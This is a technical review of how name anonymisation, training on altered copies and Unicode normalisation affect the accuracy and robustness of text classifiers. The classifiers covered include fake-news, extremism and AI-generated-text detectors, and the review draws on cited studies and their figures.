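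Missing evidence is unlikely to explain these losses, because the researchers had already removed 17 questions that depended on a name or that they could not settle. The original names may have helped the models recall plots from their training data. Extended reasoning might have reduced the losses, but the models answered without it.

### Training on anonymised text

Kleinberg, Davies and Mozes (2022), in *Textwash*, measured how anonymising both the training and test data affects accuracy. Their program replaces names, places, organisations, dates, occupations and other identifying details with numbered placeholders. They trained RoBERTa on half of 50,000 film reviews and tested whether it could classify the other half as favourable or unfavourable. Its accuracy was 92.82% with the original reviews. When they anonymised all the reviews and trained a new model, accuracy was 91.98%.

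That loss of 0.84 points means 210 more errors among 25,000 reviews. The reported precision and recall imply that about 170 of these were unfavourable reviews that the new model classified as favourable. The names of badly regarded directors may have helped the original model recognise unfavourable reviews, but the study did not test this. It also gives only one result for each version, so chance differences in training may account for part of the loss.

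In *Cloaked Classifiers*, Riabi, Mahamdi and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when only the training data or only the test data is anonymised. They trained classifiers to sort messages from extremist forums and social media into five levels by how strongly each message called for action. The table gives macro-F1, the F1 score averaged over the five levels, on a scale from 0 to 100. Each figure is an average of five training runs.

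| Names in the training texts | English, same method in test | English, raw test | French, same method in test | French, raw test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | – | 64.6 | – | 65.7 |
| Deleted | 62.1 | 60.8 | 64.1 | 66.8 |
| One placeholder for everything | 65.0 | 63.8 | 65.9 | 66.4 |
| Typed placeholders | 62.3 | 59.9 | 63.5 | 62.3 |
| A separate placeholder for each name | 65.6 | 63.5 | 64.9 | 66.1 |
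| Substitutes invented by hand | 65.5 | 64.8 | 64.7 | 64.0 |

Most of these differences are too small to interpret, because scores varied between runs by about 1 to 3.5 points in English and by up to about 8 in French. The model trained on invented English names scored only a fifth of a point higher on raw text than the model trained on the original names. Training on typed placeholders without numbers gave the lowest score on raw text in both languages, which is a weak sign that a mismatch between training and test text can reduce accuracy.

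The reverse mismatch also did little harm. A model trained on unaltered English messages scored between 62.6 and 65.2 on the five anonymised test sets, compared with 64.6 on raw text. The French model scored between 65.5 and 67.9, compared with 65.7 on raw text.

These effects are small partly because many messages hardly changed. The French test set contained 158 replaced details in 526 messages, so at least 70% of the messages stayed the same. Riabi and colleagues also kept the names of politicians, journalists and other public figures, partly so that the model could use what it had already learned about them. The results support this careful pseudonymisation, but they do not show that the classifier could work without any names.

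Large language models can lose far more accuracy when they have to find facts. Deußer and colleagues gave five models original and anonymised versions of eleven tests, most of which involved answering questions rather than classifying texts. Scores for school science, common sense and following instructions typically fell by less than five points. Scores fell by 22 to 47 points on RGB, which requires models to answer from supplied documents. A classifier that checks claims against documents would probably face a similar problem. No model did worse on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. Deußer and colleagues suggest that removing names prevented some false associations.

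They also conclude that more capable models depend more on names, because those models lost the most points. But weaker models had fewer points to lose. One of them, Teuken-7B, scored zero on two of the tests with or without names.

### Names as shortcuts

A name becomes a shortcut when it happens to appear mostly with one label in the training data. *Generalizing to the Future* (Zhu, Sheng and colleagues, 2022) used a collection of Chinese social media news in which 97% of the 29 items naming Donald Trump between 2010 and 2017 were real. In 2018, only 33% of 144 such items were real. A detector that had learned from the earlier items to label news about Trump as real would have missed many of the later fakes.

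The simplest remedy is to hide names both in training and in use. Crothers, Japkowicz and Viktor (2019), in *Towards Ethical Content-Based Detection of Online Influence Campaigns*, trained BERT to recognise sentences from 944 accounts that Reddit suspected of belonging to a Russian influence campaign. They trained a second model after replacing each name with its type, and tested both on sentences by genuine users. The last row covers sentences containing one of the campaign's ten most frequent names.

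| Measure | Names visible | Names masked |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the original task | 74.1% | 72.7% |
| False-positive rate, native English speakers | 38.8% | 36.1% |
| False-positive rate, native Russian speakers | 63.8% | 43.7% |
| False-positive rate, native Russian speakers using frequent names | 70.1% | 56.6% |

Masking reduced accuracy by 1.4 points, but it narrowed the gap in false positives between Russian and English speakers from 25 points to less than 8. Someone comparing the models only on accuracy would have chosen the unmasked one, which treated Russian speakers much worse. Neither model was fit for use on single sentences, since even the masked one wrongly flagged 44% of those by genuine Russian speakers.

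Masking also hides names that are useful. Zhu and colleagues' method, ENDEF, lets a fake-news detector read names while discouraging it from relying on them:

1. A recogniser lists the people, places and other named things in a news item.
2. A separate network reads only this list and produces a score, r_E. The detector reads the whole item and produces a score, r_P. Higher scores mean "fake".
3. During training, the system combines the two into a probability, σ(0.8 × r_P + 0.2 × r_E), where σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ).
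4. Training reduces the error of this combined probability plus 0.2 times the error of the names-only network, which therefore learns what the names alone predict.
5. In use, the system drops the names-only network and reports σ(r_P).

Suppose the names point strongly to "real" (r_E = −3), while the detector's score points to "fake" (r_P = 1). The combined probability of "fake" is σ(0.2) = 0.55, compared with σ(1) = 0.73 without the names-only network. The method works because the detector gains less from learning the link between Trump and real news once the names-only network accounts for it. The detector may still learn some of that link, since the names remain in its input.

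Zhu and colleagues trained five kinds of detector on items from before 2018 and tested them on items from 2018. ENDEF raised macro-F1 by 1.1 to 2.6 points on the Chinese posts and by 0.1 to 1.1 points on English news. They suggest that the gain was smaller in English because those texts, which were about five times as long, contained more evidence besides names. They also randomly deleted or masked some words and names during training. They did not test this augmentation separately from the names-only network, so either may have produced much of the gain. Developers can also keep the original texts and add anonymised copies, as was done for a SemEval-2026 system that detects polarising posts.

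Names can also dominate text embeddings, vectors that represent whole texts and can serve as input to a simple classifier. *What is in a name?* (Manchanda and Shivaswamy, 2025) tested 14 embedding models on three short stories. In one, Alejandro feeds an injured bird. Thirteen of the models placed this story closer to one in which Alejandro eats the bird than to one in which Jelani feeds it.

They then made 20 copies of each of many film and book summaries, changing only the names of people and countries. The average cosine similarity between copies ranged from 0.68 to 0.89 across the models, where 1 would mean that the vectors pointed in the same direction. Deleting names helped the models match similar plots. In a test of only ten sets of three texts, where similar plots had different names and dissimilar plots shared names, it raised AUROC from between 0.07 and 0.71 to at least 0.94. In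 a larger test on 1,600 machine-written summaries, deleting names brought the similarity scores closer to human ratings for 13 of the 14 models, but the gains were much smaller.

These results do not show how often a classifier built on the embeddings would change the label it gives a text. Replacing a name may move a text far in the embedding space without moving it across the boundary between two labels.

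### When the name carries the label

Some swaps change the correct label, as with the sentence about Angela Merkel. Prabhakaran and colleagues cite "he is like Hitler" and "he is like Gandhi", which should receive very different sentiment scores. Averaging over many comments reduces the effect of such cases but does not remove them. The words around a name can also cause problems. Elbouanani and colleagues excluded sentences containing phrases such as "US President Donald Trump", because inserting another politician's name would make them misleading.

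The name of a movement can be evidence of extremism. Riabi and colleagues therefore kept most organisations' names and altered radical groups' user names in ways that preserved their meaning. A developer can check doubtful texts by hiding the name and asking people to choose a label. If people cannot choose one without the name, it is not an error for the classifier to change its label when the name is swapped.

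### Errors of the name recogniser

A program usually has to find names before it can replace them, and it can miss some. Missed names leave real identities in the anonymised texts, so the test may understate the effect of removing them. Deußer and colleagues' tool found just over 91% of identifying details. If it misses each detail independently, it has only about a 62% chance of finding all five in a text that contains five. Textwash found 91% of surnames in its test data but only 83% of places, and it left "Halifax, UK" in one description of the singer Ed Sheeran.

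When a recogniser mistakes other text for a name, masking that text removes evidence unrelated to names. The recogniser that Crothers and colleagues used tagged the smiley ":D" as a person so often that it ranked among the most frequent names in the campaign's comments. They note that the smiley may have helped to distinguish those comments, so masking it could explain part of the lost accuracy. The recogniser also tagged Trump as an organisation, which would give the classifier a placeholder of the wrong type.

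Recognisers may also miss some people's names more often than others'. *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* (2025) describes how language models can mistake unusual names for other things. For example, in a sentence about finding traces of "Adomite" at a work site, the surname looks like the name of a mineral. If the recogniser misses more names from one group of people, a comparison between groups reflects the recogniser's errors as well as the classifier's bias.

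A text may be identifiable even without personal or company names. *Named Entity Swapping for Metadata Anonymization in a Text Corpus* (Greve and Sablica, 2025) describes a conference call by the chip maker AMD with the names of the company and its executives removed. Many language models could still identify the company from the combination of "Financial Analyst Day", "May 6" and "New York". Greve and Sablica break up such combinations by swapping dates, places and other details between similar passages in different documents.

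A developer can also test anonymised texts for remaining clues. In *Anonymization and Information Loss* (2025), a second language model guesses the company and the date from each text, and the text passes only if both guesses fail. A developer who only wants to measure whether verdicts depend on names can avoid the recogniser by starting from pronouns, as Prabhakaran and colleagues did, because a program can find pronouns using a short, fixed list.

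## Adding altered copies to the training data

Training a classifier on altered copies can greatly reduce its performance loss on disguised text, but the benefit varies by task. In one study, altering a tenth of the training texts cut BERT's largest loss on disguised COVID-19 misinformation from 21% to 6%, with almost no effect on its performance on ordinary posts. The same treatment hardly helped with disguised offensive tweets. Several recent systems are trained on altered texts without any measurement of how much those texts help.

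### The procedure

1. Split the labelled texts into a training set, a validation set for choosing settings, and a test set for measuring the finished classifier.
2. Copy some or all of the training texts.
3. Alter the copies with a program and leave the originals as they are.
4. Give each copy the label of its original, unless the change has made that label wrong.
5. Remove any copies that the program left unchanged, mix the rest with the originals, and train.
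6. Test the classifier on unaltered and on altered texts, and report the two results separately.

Developers have to split the data into training and test sets before making the altered copies. Otherwise, an original may end up in the training set and its copy in the test set, and the classifier may then get the copy right only because it was trained on nearly the same text with the same label.

Evaluations should report results on altered and ordinary texts separately, because an average can hide a loss on ordinary texts. If a classifier gains four points on altered texts and loses four on ordinary ones, its average over equal numbers of both stays the same, but it does worse for most operators, who receive far more ordinary texts.

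The developer also has to decide what share of the letters to change in each copy. Changing only 5% or 10% of the letters to homoglyphs causes much of the drop in performance that homoglyphs can produce in AI-text detectors, so training on copies with 30% changed may do little to help the classifier with lightly altered texts. If the share varies from copy to copy, the developer doesn't have to guess what share an evader will choose.

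If each altered copy contains only one kind of change, the developer can later retrain without one kind and see which test results get worse. Copies that combine several changes are closer to what some evaders write, but they make it harder to tell which change the classifier has learned to ignore.

### Why every class needs altered copies

Suppose a developer trains a detector of AI-generated text on 1,000 human and 1,000 machine texts and adds 500 copies with homoglyphs. The table compares two ways of choosing the copies.

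| Texts copied | Human texts with homoglyphs | Machine texts with homoglyphs | Share of texts with homoglyphs that are machine-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine texts only | 0 | 500 | 100% |
| Both classes equally | 250 | 250 | 50% |

In the first training set, the rule "Cyrillic letters mean machine" is right all 500 times, and it is much easier to learn than differences in style. A detector trained on this set will probably catch nearly every machine-written essay with homoglyphs, but it will also flag human essays that contain them. In the second set, the same rule is right only half the time, so the detector has to use other evidence. A one-sided test would not show the first detector's false positives.

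Making equal numbers of altered copies from each class is correct here only because the classes are the same size. If 10% of the training messages are spam, about 10% of the altered copies should be spam too. Equal numbers would make half of the altered copies spam, and the classifier would again learn to treat odd characters as a sign of spam.

Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2021), in *Interpreting the Robustness of Neural NLP Models to Textual Perturbations*, showed how easily models learn such a rule. They gave each text in three datasets one of two labels at random, so that its content could not predict the label. They then altered texts in only one of the two groups and trained four models, including BERT and RoBERTa, to predict the labels. They measured how much the models relied on the alteration as follows:

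Learnability = accuracy on altered test texts from that group − accuracy on the same texts unaltered

When every training text in the group was altered, learnability reached its maximum of 1. The models gave every altered text the label of the altered group and gave its unaltered version the other label. Some models learned to link the change to the label even when only a small share of the group contained it. On film reviews, digits in place of letters were the easiest of the eight changes to learn, look-alike letters were second and random capitals were fourth.

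A real training set also contains genuine evidence for each label, so a classifier would probably rely less on the alteration. But the experiment shows that models can readily use look-alikes and capitals as evidence when they occur in only one class.

A classifier may also link odd characters with one class even when nobody has added altered copies to its training data. In *Different Time, Different Language*, Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026) fine-tuned a Czech version of RoBERTa to detect AI-generated text. It correctly labelled 71.6% of essays by native-speaking schoolchildren as human. The essays contained non-breaking spaces, which look like ordinary spaces but have a different code point. When the researchers replaced these with ordinary spaces, the figure fell to 42.4%. The training texts contained no non-breaking spaces, so the researchers suspect that the detector had learned to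 treat rare tokens in general as a sign of human writing.

They tried to break this link by adding random Unicode characters and unusual spaces, both in training and when running the detector. The detector then labelled 62.3% of the children's essays correctly, and its accuracy on essays by non-native speakers rose from 52.4% to 67.4%. However, it missed 12.6% of texts written by the language model Llama, up from 7.3%. The new version also standardised punctuation and was trained for fewer passes over the data, so the added characters and spaces may not account for all of these changes.

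### The mdok-style system

*mdok-style at SemEval-2026 Task 9* describes a system that trains on homoglyphs, changes of case and anonymisation together. SemEval is a yearly competition for systems that analyse language. The main part of Task 9 was to decide whether an online post in any of 22 languages expressed polarisation, meaning hostile division between groups. The team made four kinds of altered copy.

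| Kind of copy | What the program does | What the team wanted to achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymised | Replaces e-mail addresses, user mentions and telephone numbers with [EMAIL], [USER] and [PHONE] | Less reliance on personal details |
| Lower-cased | Turns all capitals into small letters | Verdicts that do not depend on case |
| Upper-cased | Turns all small letters into capitals | Verdicts that do not depend on case |
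| Homoglyphs | Replaces some characters with look-alikes from another script | Resistance to evasion |

The team merged the official training and development texts and removed duplicates. For validation, it set aside 100 polarised and 100 other posts in each language, 4,400 in all. It then enlarged the training set by 20%, adding up to 5% for each kind of copy. The team does not mention choosing which texts to copy by label, so both classes probably contributed.

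The team trained one classifier for all the languages, using Qwen3-32B, a language model that supports more than 100 languages. They used QLoRA, which compresses the model's original weights and trains only a small set of additional ones. They made a single pass over the training data.

The two case changes mainly added copies in nine of the 22 languages, such as English, Polish and Swahili. The other 13, including Bengali and Nepali, have no capital letters, so a case-changed copy without Latin letters would have been identical to the original, and the team would have discarded it as a duplicate.

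Anonymisation replaced only addresses, user mentions and telephone numbers, so posts without them stayed the same. It did not replace the names of politicians or groups, so the anonymised copies could not stop the classifier from linking a politician's name with polarisation. Zhu and colleagues' names-only network deals with this problem more directly.

The system's macro-F1 ranged from 0.63 for Khmer to 0.92 for Chinese. It beat the competition's baseline by an average of 3.3 points and came first in Italian. The team did not train a version without the altered copies, or one with only one kind of altered copy, so these results do not show what any of the changes contributed. The official test posts also had no deliberate alterations. The claim that the system is more robust therefore rests on the team's earlier work with AI-generated text.

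The average gain over the baseline was 4.8 points in the nine languages with capitals and 2.2 points in the other thirteen. This is only weak evidence that the case changes helped, because Qwen may also be better at the European languages that make up most of the first group. Telugu, which has no capitals, had the largest gain, at almost 24 points.

In another part of the competition, the team made a gain of this size without the four kinds of altered copy. It trained a different model, Gemma 3 27B, to identify the type of polarisation, such as political or religious. That system beat its baseline by an average of 4.3 points.

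### Where the homoglyph copies came from

The idea came from the group's work on AI-text detection. In *Authorship Obfuscation in Multilingual Machine-Generated Text Detection*, Macko, Moro and colleagues (2024) tested ten ways of disguising machine-written news against 37 detectors in 11 languages. Two of the ten used homoglyphs, which are look-alike characters. One swapped nine Latin letters for Cyrillic ones and inserted invisible characters. The other used the whole confusables table, which lists look-alike characters and the letters they imitate. Homoglyphs reached a success rate of 70% in some languages.

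The researchers also trained detectors on disguised texts and found that this made the detectors more robust in most cases. They left disguised human texts out of their experiments because they were unsure whether a text still counts as human after a machine has modified it. This concern is reasonable for paraphrasing, where a language model chooses new words, but much less convincing for homoglyphs, because swapping letters by a fixed rule keeps the writer's words and style.

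For its next system, described in *Increasing the Robustness of the Fine-tuned Multilingual Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (Macko, Moro and Srba, 2025), the group again added disguised texts for only one class, this time about 120,000 machine texts and no human ones. The disguises were translation into another language and back, paraphrasing by ChatGPT, and word changes chosen to fool detectors. They did not include homoglyphs. The table compares two versions of the multilingual language model mDeBERTa. In it, "familiar data" means texts from the same collections as the training texts.

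| Test data | AUROC, ordinary training | AUROC, with disguised texts | Machine texts caught at 5% FPR, ordinary training | Machine texts caught at 5% FPR, with disguised texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar news | 0.994 | 0.996 | 98.8% | 98.0% |
| Familiar social media | 0.975 | 0.954 | 88.6% | 77.5% |
| Unfamiliar texts from SemEval-2024 | 0.831 | 0.867 | 0% | 68.4% |
| Unfamiliar texts from many datasets | 0.550 | 0.667 | 0% | 5.0% |

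The zeros mean that no usable threshold kept false positives as low as 5%. Training on disguised texts improved the detector's performance on unfamiliar data, which matters more to an operator who cannot predict what people will submit. On social media, the detector caught 11 percentage points fewer machine texts, although the study describes the loss on familiar data as small.

The disguised texts may not have caused these changes. The second version of the model was also trained on additional ordinary human texts, which alone could have reduced false positives. The researchers did not test disguised human texts, so their results cannot show whether the detector had learned to treat signs of disguise as evidence that a machine wrote the text.

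A few months later, the group added homoglyphs to its training data. In *mdok of KInIT*, Macko (2025) altered "a small portion" of the training texts this way and fine-tuned Qwen3-14B to distinguish human from machine writing. On 2,000 unfamiliar texts, the model had an AUROC of 0.700 and an F1 score of 0.67, compared with 0.648 and 0.55 for the same model with ordinary fine-tuning.

These gains do not show the effect of homoglyphs alone either, because the new version also trained on the competition's validation texts. Macko also used the same 2,000 unfamiliar texts to choose the best saved version of the model and to measure its reported score, which favours the new version. The study reports no results on texts with homoglyphs.

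*mcdok at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (2026), which adapts the method to machine-written code, reports that mdok came first in both parts of the 2025 competition. In the second part, systems had to distinguish six degrees of cooperation between a person and a machine. Macko describes altering texts with homoglyphs only for the first part, so the win in the second must have had other causes.

### What training on altered texts recovered

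Huertas-García, Martín and colleagues (2024) measured the effect better in an older study, *Camouflage is all you need*. They trained classifiers to detect offensive tweets and false posts about COVID-19. A program chose important words and disguised them by replacing letters with digits or similar symbols, inserting punctuation, or changing the order of syllables. The harder versions also used look-alike letters from other alphabets. The program disguised about 15% of the words in some test sets and 65% in others.

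The researchers compared three language models: an uncased version of BERT, mBART and Pythia. They trained each on ordinary texts, and then again with 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the training texts altered. The altered texts replaced their originals, so the training set stayed the same size and extra data cannot explain an improvement.

According to the study's introduction, the largest losses with ordinary training were 14% for offensive language and 26% for misinformation. The detailed results include a 16% loss for Pythia on offensive language, so the 14% figure is slightly too low. The 26% loss was for mBART, whose macro-F1 fell from 0.96 to about 0.7.

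The table shows what BERT recovered when the program altered the training texts once, before training. "Largest loss" is the biggest drop on any of six sets of disguised texts.

| Training texts altered | Offensive tweets, F1 on unaltered texts | Offensive tweets, largest loss | Misinformation, F1 on unaltered texts | Misinformation, largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.778 | 14% | 0.968 | 21% |
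| 10% | 0.787 | 13% | 0.965 | 6% |
| 25% | 0.785 | 12% | 0.965 | 5% |
| 50% | 0.789 | 11% | 0.960 | 4% |
| 75% | 0.796 | 10% | 0.952 | 4% |
| 100% | 0.419 | – | 0.944 | 3% |

For misinformation, altering 10% of the training texts brought most of the benefit. Altering more reduced the remaining loss only slightly, while accuracy on ordinary posts gradually fell. For offensive tweets, the benefit was small at every level. The study does not explain the difference between the tasks. It may be because a single insult often decides whether a tweet is offensive, so a classifier that cannot recognise the disguised word has little other evidence to use.

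BERT's score of 0.419 suggests that it had stopped distinguishing offensive tweets from inoffensive ones. If 72% of the tweets are inoffensive and a classifier calls every tweet inoffensive, its F1 score is 0.84 for that class and 0 for the other, an average of about 0.419. Pythia had a similar problem when all of its training tweets were altered. Its score fell by only 1% on disguised tweets, the smallest loss of any Pythia version in this task, but this was of little use because it scored only 0.431 on ordinary tweets.

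Results for the other models varied just as much. Altering half of the training texts reduced mBART's largest loss on misinformation from 26% to 3%, while its score on ordinary posts stayed at about 0.95. Altering 75% of the texts reduced Pythia's largest loss on offensive tweets from 16% to 9%, but also lowered its score on ordinary tweets from 0.719 to 0.625.

Huertas-García and colleagues also had the program generate fresh alterations during training, so that the model could see several versions of the same text. This should make it harder to memorise particular misspellings. The researchers conclude that it made the models more resilient, but their results do not show a consistent advantage over fixed alterations. With between 10% and 75% of texts altered, BERT's average loss on tweets was 6–7% with fixed alterations and 6–8% with fresh ones. For misinformation, it was 2–3% with fixed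 and 2–4% with fresh.

Fixed and fresh alterations differed most in their results when all the training texts were altered, but neither method was always better. On tweets, BERT failed with fixed alterations and scored 0.753 with fresh ones. On misinformation, Pythia scored 0.794 with fixed alterations and failed with fresh ones, at 0.344.

Chance may explain many of the smaller differences, because the study gives only one result for each setting. As the share of altered tweets rose from 10% to 25% and then 50%, mBART's score on ordinary tweets fell from 0.733 to 0.633, then rose to 0.729. Differences of a few points between neighbouring settings therefore mean little.

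The results also provide little evidence about homoglyphs alone, because most of the disguises used digits, symbols and punctuation. Some of the benefit was specific to these disguises. When a different program altered the misinformation posts, adding altered copies to the training data reduced BERT's loss only from 9% to between 4% and 8%.

### Separating robustness from extra training

Augmentation usually enlarges the training set, which can improve a classifier even if the alterations teach it nothing. It then sees some texts more often and may train for more steps. Three training sets can separate these effects:

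| Training set | What it adds |
|---|---|
| 10,000 originals | Nothing; this is the starting point |
| 10,000 originals and 2,000 of them repeated unaltered | More training on the same texts |
| 10,000 originals and altered copies of the same 2,000 | More training and the alterations |

The difference between the last two rows is the effect of the alterations. The developer should repeat each training run with several random seeds and test every classifier on both ordinary and altered texts. The developer can then measure what each kind of change contributes by leaving out one kind at a time and replacing the copies altered that way with unaltered repeats.

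For a system like the one for polarisation, this would take at least six training runs: one with all four kinds of copy, one with only repeats, and four that each leave out one kind. The team may have decided against this partly because its experiments already took about 300 hours of computing on large graphics processors. A smaller model would need less computing, although the results might not fully apply to the larger one.

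Zhang and colleagues added altered texts of both classes to the original training data and measured the gain on altered test texts. They used the same number of training steps in every experiment, which partly controlled for extra training. The gains were largest for the changes that models could most easily learn to recognise, with rank correlations of 0.75 to 0.85 across the three datasets. Look-alike letters were among the easiest changes to recognise, so they should be good candidates for augmentation.

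They argue that this is not simply because models had more to gain on those changes. However, their results do not rule out that explanation, since the changes that were easiest to learn also tended to do the most damage before augmentation. If a change lowers a classifier's score by only one point, training on altered copies can recover at most about one point on those texts. Developers should therefore measure the damage first and concentrate on the changes that cause the most.

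### Weighing the gain against the cost

Zhang and colleagues did not examine what augmentation does to accuracy on ordinary texts. An operator needs to know this, because a small loss on every ordinary message can outweigh a large gain on a few disguised ones. The break-even share is the share of disguised texts at which the two balance:

Break-even share = loss on ordinary texts ÷ (loss on ordinary texts + gain on disguised texts)

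For BERT on misinformation with fixed alterations, altering 10% of the training texts lowered the score on ordinary posts by 0.003 and raised the score on the most damaging disguised posts from about 0.76 to 0.91. The altered training texts therefore improve the overall result if more than about 2% of posts (0.003 ÷ (0.003 + 0.15)) are disguised this heavily.

When they altered all the training texts, the score on ordinary posts fell by 0.023 and the score on disguised posts rose to about 0.92. Altering all the texts therefore scores better overall than ordinary training only if more than about 13% of posts are disguised. To score better than altering 10% of the texts, it needs a share above about 70%, because the additional alterations lowered the score on ordinary posts by 0.02 and raised the score on disguised ones by only 0.01. Few operators receive that much disguised text, so altering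 10% is the better choice in this case.

The calculation is approximate because F1 scores, unlike accuracy, do not average across groups of texts, and a difference of 0.003 could be due to chance. It also treats all errors as equally serious. A mail provider may accept more mistakes on ordinary messages to stop a few dangerous phishing attempts, but a university that uses a detector to accuse students of cheating should be much less willing to accept false positives.

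## Cleaning the text before it is classified

A developer can also turn "pаrcel", spelled with a Cyrillic "а", back into "parcel" before the classifier reads it. Programmers call this normalisation, which means converting variant characters to one standard form by fixed rules. It needs no training data and takes almost no computing time, but it can damage legitimate text. A developer who cleans only the training texts can also end up with a detector that misses almost nine in ten machine-written texts containing look-alike characters.

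### A pipeline in four steps

Shill and Nandi cleaned texts by removing zero-width characters, replacing look-alike characters using a lookup table, and converting the text to a Unicode form called NFKC. In one version they also reduced every run of spaces to a single space. The table below shows these steps applied to a disguised version of "Free parcel today". A dot stands for an ordinary space and ⟨ZW⟩ for a zero-width space.

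| Step | Text after the step | What the step repairs | Characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised text | Ｆｒｅｅ·pаr⟨ZW⟩cel···today | – | 20 |
| 1. Remove invisible characters | Ｆｒｅｅ·pаrcel···today | The break inside "parcel" | 19 |
| 2. Replace look-alikes by table | Ｆｒｅｅ·parcel···today | The Cyrillic "а" | 19 |
| 3. Apply NFKC | Free·parcel···today | The full-width letters | 19 |
| 4. Collapse spaces | Free·parcel·today | The two extra spaces | 17 |

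NFKC is one of Unicode's four normalisation forms, which use two kinds of equivalence. Canonical equivalence covers different encodings of the same character, such as "é" stored as one code point or as "e" plus a separate accent. Compatibility equivalence covers variants of a character that have their own code points, such as the wide Latin letters used in Japanese text, the joined letters "ﬁ" or the raised "²". NFKC replaces these variants with ordinary characters and stores accented letters as single code points where it can.

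NFKC converts the full-width "ａ" (U+FF41) to the Latin "a" because it is a variant of that letter, but leaves the Cyrillic "а" unchanged because it is a separate letter. A developer who applies only NFKC will therefore miss the most common homoglyphs in English text. NFKC can also change the meaning of legitimate text, since it turns "10²" into "102".

The order of the steps matters for a few characters. The developer paultendo reports in *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters* that NFKC and Unicode's list of look-alikes convert 31 characters differently. One example is the old-fashioned long "ſ", which NFKC turns into "s" and the list turns into "f". "Congreſs" therefore becomes "Congress" if NFKC comes first and "Congrefs" if the list does. Collapsing spaces should come last, because NFKC turns several unusual spaces into ordinary ones.

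Some languages need invisible characters to write words correctly. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026), a standard for detecting deceptive text, gives the example of a Persian word whose meaning changes from "a letter" to "names of" if the invisible character that keeps two of its letters from joining is removed. Removing a similar character from the Sinhala name of Sri Lanka makes the first part look wrong. An operator who receives text in such languages should remove invisible characters only where they appear between Latin letters.

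Mady and colleagues' pipeline changes more. It removes every invisible formatting character, turns curly quotation marks and dashes into plain ones, and strips accents, so "é" becomes "e". Stripping accents does little harm in English, but in German it turns "schön" ("beautiful") into "schon" ("already"). In one of their examples, a sentence in random case also comes out in lower case, although none of the five steps they list changes case. It is worth checking the code for this before copying the pipeline.

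### How much of the text comes back

Cleaning almost perfectly restores text that has had zero-width characters inserted. On Shill and Nandi's similarity scale, where 1 means identical to the original, inserting the characters lowered the score to 0.000 and cleaning raised it to 0.999. Cleaning restored 97% of the documents byte for byte. The other 3% differed only because NFKC had also changed characters that were in the original.

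For homoglyphs, cleaning raised similarity from 0.118 to 0.988 but restored only 31% of the documents exactly. The exact-match rate was low because the program that disguised the texts replaced capital "I" with either a Greek or a Cyrillic look-alike, and the table contained only the Greek one. Capital "I" is so common in English that this one missing pair affected most documents.

Those last characters made little difference to detectors of AI-generated text. After cleaning, with thresholds unchanged, each of the nine detectors caught between 86% and 104% as many machine texts with homoglyphs as it had caught unaltered ones. The 104% was for RADAR, which caught only about 24% of unaltered texts, so the increase was roughly seven texts out of 720. Cleaning also reduced false positives. A simple detector based on average token probability had flagged 98.5% of human texts with zero-width characters,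 but flagged only 1.0% after cleaning.

Extra spaces need a separate cleaning step. Without it, the RoBERTa classifier caught none of the machine-generated texts that contained them, but with it the classifier caught 90% as many as in the unaltered set. Cleaning did not help with synonyms or paraphrases, because fixed rules cannot recover the original words.

### Unicode's list of look-alikes

*Unicode Security Mechanisms* (Unicode Technical Standard 39) comes with the most complete public list of look-alikes, which has about 6,565 characters according to Paultendo. The list assigns each character a prototype, which is one or more characters that stand for a group of similar shapes. For example, the prototype of the Cyrillic "с" is the Latin "c", and the prototype of "œ" is "oe".

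The Unicode Consortium intends the list for comparing strings. A program calculates a "skeleton" for each string as follows:

1. Separate accents from their letters.
2. Remove characters that are normally invisible.
3. Replace every remaining character with its prototype.
4. Separate any accents that the replacement has introduced.

Two strings are confusable if their skeletons are identical. (Text that runs from right to left needs reordering first.) "Paypal" spelled with two Cyrillic letters has the same skeleton as the real name, so a website can refuse to register it as a new user name.

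A skeleton is often unreadable. The prototypes of "1", "0" and "m" are "l", "O" and "rn", so the skeleton of "10 minutes" is "lO rninutes". This doesn't matter in a comparison, because the program converts both strings in the same way. But it would be harmful as input for a classifier, because "rninutes" breaks into fragments just as a word with a Cyrillic letter does. The standard warns that the mappings "should definitely not be used as a 'normalization' of identifiers" (names such as user names and web addresses). The same objection applies to ordinary prose, which people expect to be readable.

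The list also groups two visibly different characters together if both look like a third. The Consortium tolerates some overly broad matches because a finer measure of similarity would need more computing and better data. It also doesn't guarantee that a mapping will stay the same in the next version, so a detector that reads skeletons could score the same text differently after a routine software update.

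A phishing filter can use skeletons as intended, by comparing each word's skeleton with those of well-known company names. If "pаypаl" has the same skeleton as "paypal" but different characters, the filter has found a disguised name, and it can still pass the original message to the classifier.

### A short table against the full list

Shill and Nandi compared a table of 47 hand-picked pairs with the 1,861 entries in Unicode's list that map to basic Latin letters, digits and punctuation. The hand-picked table contains 26 Cyrillic characters, 19 Greek ones and two others. They applied both to texts from RAID and DetectRL.

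| Texts | Table | Swapped characters restored | Unaltered documents changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAID | 47 pairs | 99.3% | 2.8% |
| RAID | Full list | 99.9% | 15.3% |
| DetectRL | 47 pairs | 61.8% | 0.8% |
| DetectRL | Full list | 98.0% | 2.0% |

The short table does well on RAID because it covers the characters that RAID's program uses. It left 38% of the swapped characters in place on DetectRL, which gives a better idea of what happens when an evader uses characters the developer did not expect.

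The next table covers RAID only. It shows how many machine texts with homoglyphs each detector caught after cleaning, as a percentage of the number it caught when the texts were unaltered. The last column shows whether the full list made the detector flag more unaltered human texts.

| Detector | 47 pairs | Full list | More false positives with the full list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 97% | 98% | Yes |
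| Fast-DetectGPT on GPT-Neo | 95% | 95% | No |
| Fast-DetectGPT on GPT-2 XL | 92% | 92% | Yes |
| Fast-DetectGPT on GPT-2 | 90% | 93% | Yes |
| Lastde | 87% | 80% | No |
| Average token probability | 93% | 86% | No |
| Average token rank | 86% | 82% | No |
| RADAR | 104% | 105% | No |
| RoBERTa classifier | 94% | 81% | Yes |

The short table did not raise false positives for any detector. The full list did at least as well as the short table for five of the nine detectors, so Shill and Nandi's conclusion that it fails to restore detection is too harsh. The full list did clearly worse for the RoBERTa classifier, Lastde and the two simple detectors.

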